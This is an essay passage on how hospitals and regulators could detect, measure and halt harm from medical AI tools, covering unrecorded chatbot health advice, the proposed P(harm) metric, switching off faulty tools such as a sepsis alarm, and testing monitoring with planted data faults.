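These systems all depend on a hospital or clinic having been involved. KFF's survey found that 29% of American adults, roughly 77 million people, use AI for health information at least monthly. Even if each had only one such conversation a month, there would be about 2.5 million conversations a day. One extra serious injury per 100,000 conversations would mean about 9,000 such injuries a year.

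*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that harm from a chatbot's health information leaves no record outside the company that runs the chatbot. Its first example is a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, and he went to hospital with paranoia and hallucinations from bromide poisoning. His doctors learned that he had used a chatbot only after days of treatment, and they were never able to see the conversation.

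The argument is that harm could go unnoticed because researchers and doctors cannot see the conversations, and the people harmed may not realise that the advice was wrong. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that a lump is harmless, they may be diagnosed with cancer a year later and never connect the diagnosis to the advice. If a doctor had given the same advice, it would at least be in the patient's notes.

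There is sometimes a record. Many people can reread their old conversations, and the bromide case became public because a patient told his doctors what he had done. But a late cancer diagnosis is not rare enough to make a doctor ask questions, as bromide poisoning is. So the known cases are probably the unusual ones, and they give little idea of how many there are in total.

DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a legal right to their own health conversations, and want harmful ones to enter a reporting system like the one for drugs. Companies would disclose which health conversations they flag internally. Independent researchers would also get access, so that companies aren't the only ones deciding what counts as harm. DeVerna and colleagues accept that this would mean sharing very private information, and that the rules would have to define who may see it and under what protections.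 They also note that large online platforms in the European Union have fallen well short of complying with similar access rules.

Even with access to conversations, researchers would not know what happened to the person afterwards. To find out, they would have to link conversations to medical records, with the patient's consent, and compare people who used the chatbot with similar people who did not.

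### A number for accumulating harm

People who debate AI safety sometimes state their "P(doom)", the probability they give to a catastrophe caused by AI. Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker (2026), in *From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare*, propose something hospitals could measure instead. It is meant to detect accumulative risk from small changes in diagnosis, triage, training or staff behaviour. They list five ways such harm could build up:

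- the software and the clinician disagree about complex patients;
- clinicians accept wrong advice because of automation bias;
- experienced staff lose skills, or trainees never acquire them;
- chatbots give the public bad advice about how urgently to seek care;
- one company's product or underlying model fails in many institutions at once.

They consider the fifth the least developed, though it matters most for the argument about catastrophe. They treat all five as hypotheses to monitor and do not claim to have shown widespread harm.

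P(harm) is the estimated probability that a case in which staff used the AI ends in a serious outcome within a set period, adjusted for how ill the patients were and how the hospital works. The hospital first decides which outcomes are serious enough to count and how long to follow patients, and independent reviewers then examine the cases. Each use of each version of a tool has its own estimate.

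Suppose 10,000 comparable patients pass through wards with the sepsis alarm, and 300 of them die or need intensive care within a week, so P(harm) is 3%. If the rate without the alarm would have been 2.7%, the alarm harmed 30 people, but if it would have been 3.3%, the alarm spared 30. P(harm) is the same in both cases, which is why Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker say that it does not measure harm caused by AI unless researchers add a valid comparison. The name is misleading because readers will naturally take a P(harm) of 3% to mean that the software harms 3% of patients.

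The number is more useful for monitoring one tool over time. If it rises from 3% to 4% just after an update, with no change in the patients, the hospital has good reason to investigate. A company could make the comparison much stronger by sending each update to a randomly chosen half of its hospitals first.

Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker both have business interests in this field. Loaiza-Bonilla co-founded and owns shares in two companies, Massive Bio and AEQUIS AI, and is an inventor on four AI patents or applications. Thaker is affiliated with a company called Bayta Systems. They declare these interests, and readers can check their definition without trusting them. Still, people who sell AI may prefer monitoring after sale to stricter tests before it, and a hospital that used P(harm) instead of a trial would give up the better evidence.

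### Who can switch a tool off?

Noticing the harm is only part of the delay in withdrawing a tool. Suppose the year in the first example consists of 300 days to notice a problem, 40 to trace it to the software, 20 to decide what to do and 5 to switch the tool off everywhere. At 10 injuries a day, noticing in half the time would prevent 1,500 injuries. Deciding what to do and switching the tool off in a single day would prevent only 240, but planning for that is much cheaper than improving monitoring.

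The maker usually starts the recall of an FDA-authorised device. A hospital can stop using any tool itself, but it has to know who may give the order. Health Data Management distinguishes among the powers to override one output, to suspend the tool across a unit and to decide that it is safe to restart. A nurse needs to be able to override an output during a night shift, but decisions to suspend or restart the tool may belong to a committee that meets once a month, unless the hospital has named someone who can act sooner.

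Provider groups are lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). A maker that receives data from every customer could be the first to notice a pattern of harm, and could disable a faulty version everywhere within minutes. But doing so loses the maker money and invites lawsuits, and device makers have a poor record of reporting injuries, so hospitals should keep their own power to stop using a tool.

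Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to prepare a substitute way of working before they install a tool, so that care can continue if they have to pause it. Drills can show whether the plan works. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* reproduces the list, which ranks unpreparedness for a "digital darkness" event, a sudden loss of computer systems, second, after the misuse of chatbots. A drill for a faulty AI tool differs from an outage drill because staff have to stop relying on one tool while the other systems keep working.

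A hospital group that has lost the staff or skill to work without an AI tool might keep using one it knew was faulty, because switching it off would injure even more patients.

Hospitals seldom publicise decisions to switch off AI. Finlayson and colleagues described one case in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021. The University of Michigan's hospital turned off Epic's sepsis alarm in April 2020, after the pandemic had changed the mix of patients and the alarm was producing too many false alerts. Staff could easily notice this failure because the alerts kept interrupting them. Missed patients would have been harder to notice because the alarm would have stayed silent.

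Less encouragingly, more than 100 organisations were still using the product's original version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan researchers published its poor results and three years after Epic released a better one. Some may have adjusted it or found that it worked well enough for their own patients. The heart drugs, by contrast, lost three quarters of their sales soon after a trial measured deaths.

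### Testing the monitors

Safety teams could test how quickly hospitals notice a fault without exposing anyone to one. They would secretly give a monitoring group an altered copy of its performance data, in which the sepsis alarm's sensitivity seems to fall from 80% to 60%, and count the days until somebody reports the problem. Analysts need about 80 septic patients from before the change and 80 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting this fall. One hospital with 500 such patients a year would take about two months to see 80 after the change. If 300 such hospitals pooled their data, they would admit that many in a few hours, but doctors would still need time to confirm each diagnosis.

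Pooling matters even more for small faults. A single hospital would take 13 years to detect a fall from 80% to 78%, and the software would have changed many times by then. The 300 hospitals together could detect it in about 16 days. With such a fault, the alarm would miss ten more patients a year at each hospital, or 3,000 across all 300.

Regulators could also study past faults by recording, for each recall of an AI device, when the fault began, when someone first reported it, when the last hospital stopped using the faulty version and how many patients it had affected by then. If most serious faults lasted days or weeks and monitoring found them before patients were injured, there would be much less reason to fear late discovery. If they typically lasted years, or were discovered only through lawsuits or by chance, the fear of large-scale harm would be justified. These records would miss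 any fault that nobody has found, so regulators would still need the planted faults.

A sample of emergency departments could ask every patient whether they had consulted a chatbot before coming, and ask permission to read the conversation. Doctors would then judge whether the advice had delayed treatment or prompted a needless visit. The survey would miss people who stayed at home, whether they recovered or died, so it could not give a complete rate of harm. But if bad advice had delayed even one in 100 seriously ill patients, a few thousand interviews would be enough to detect it.
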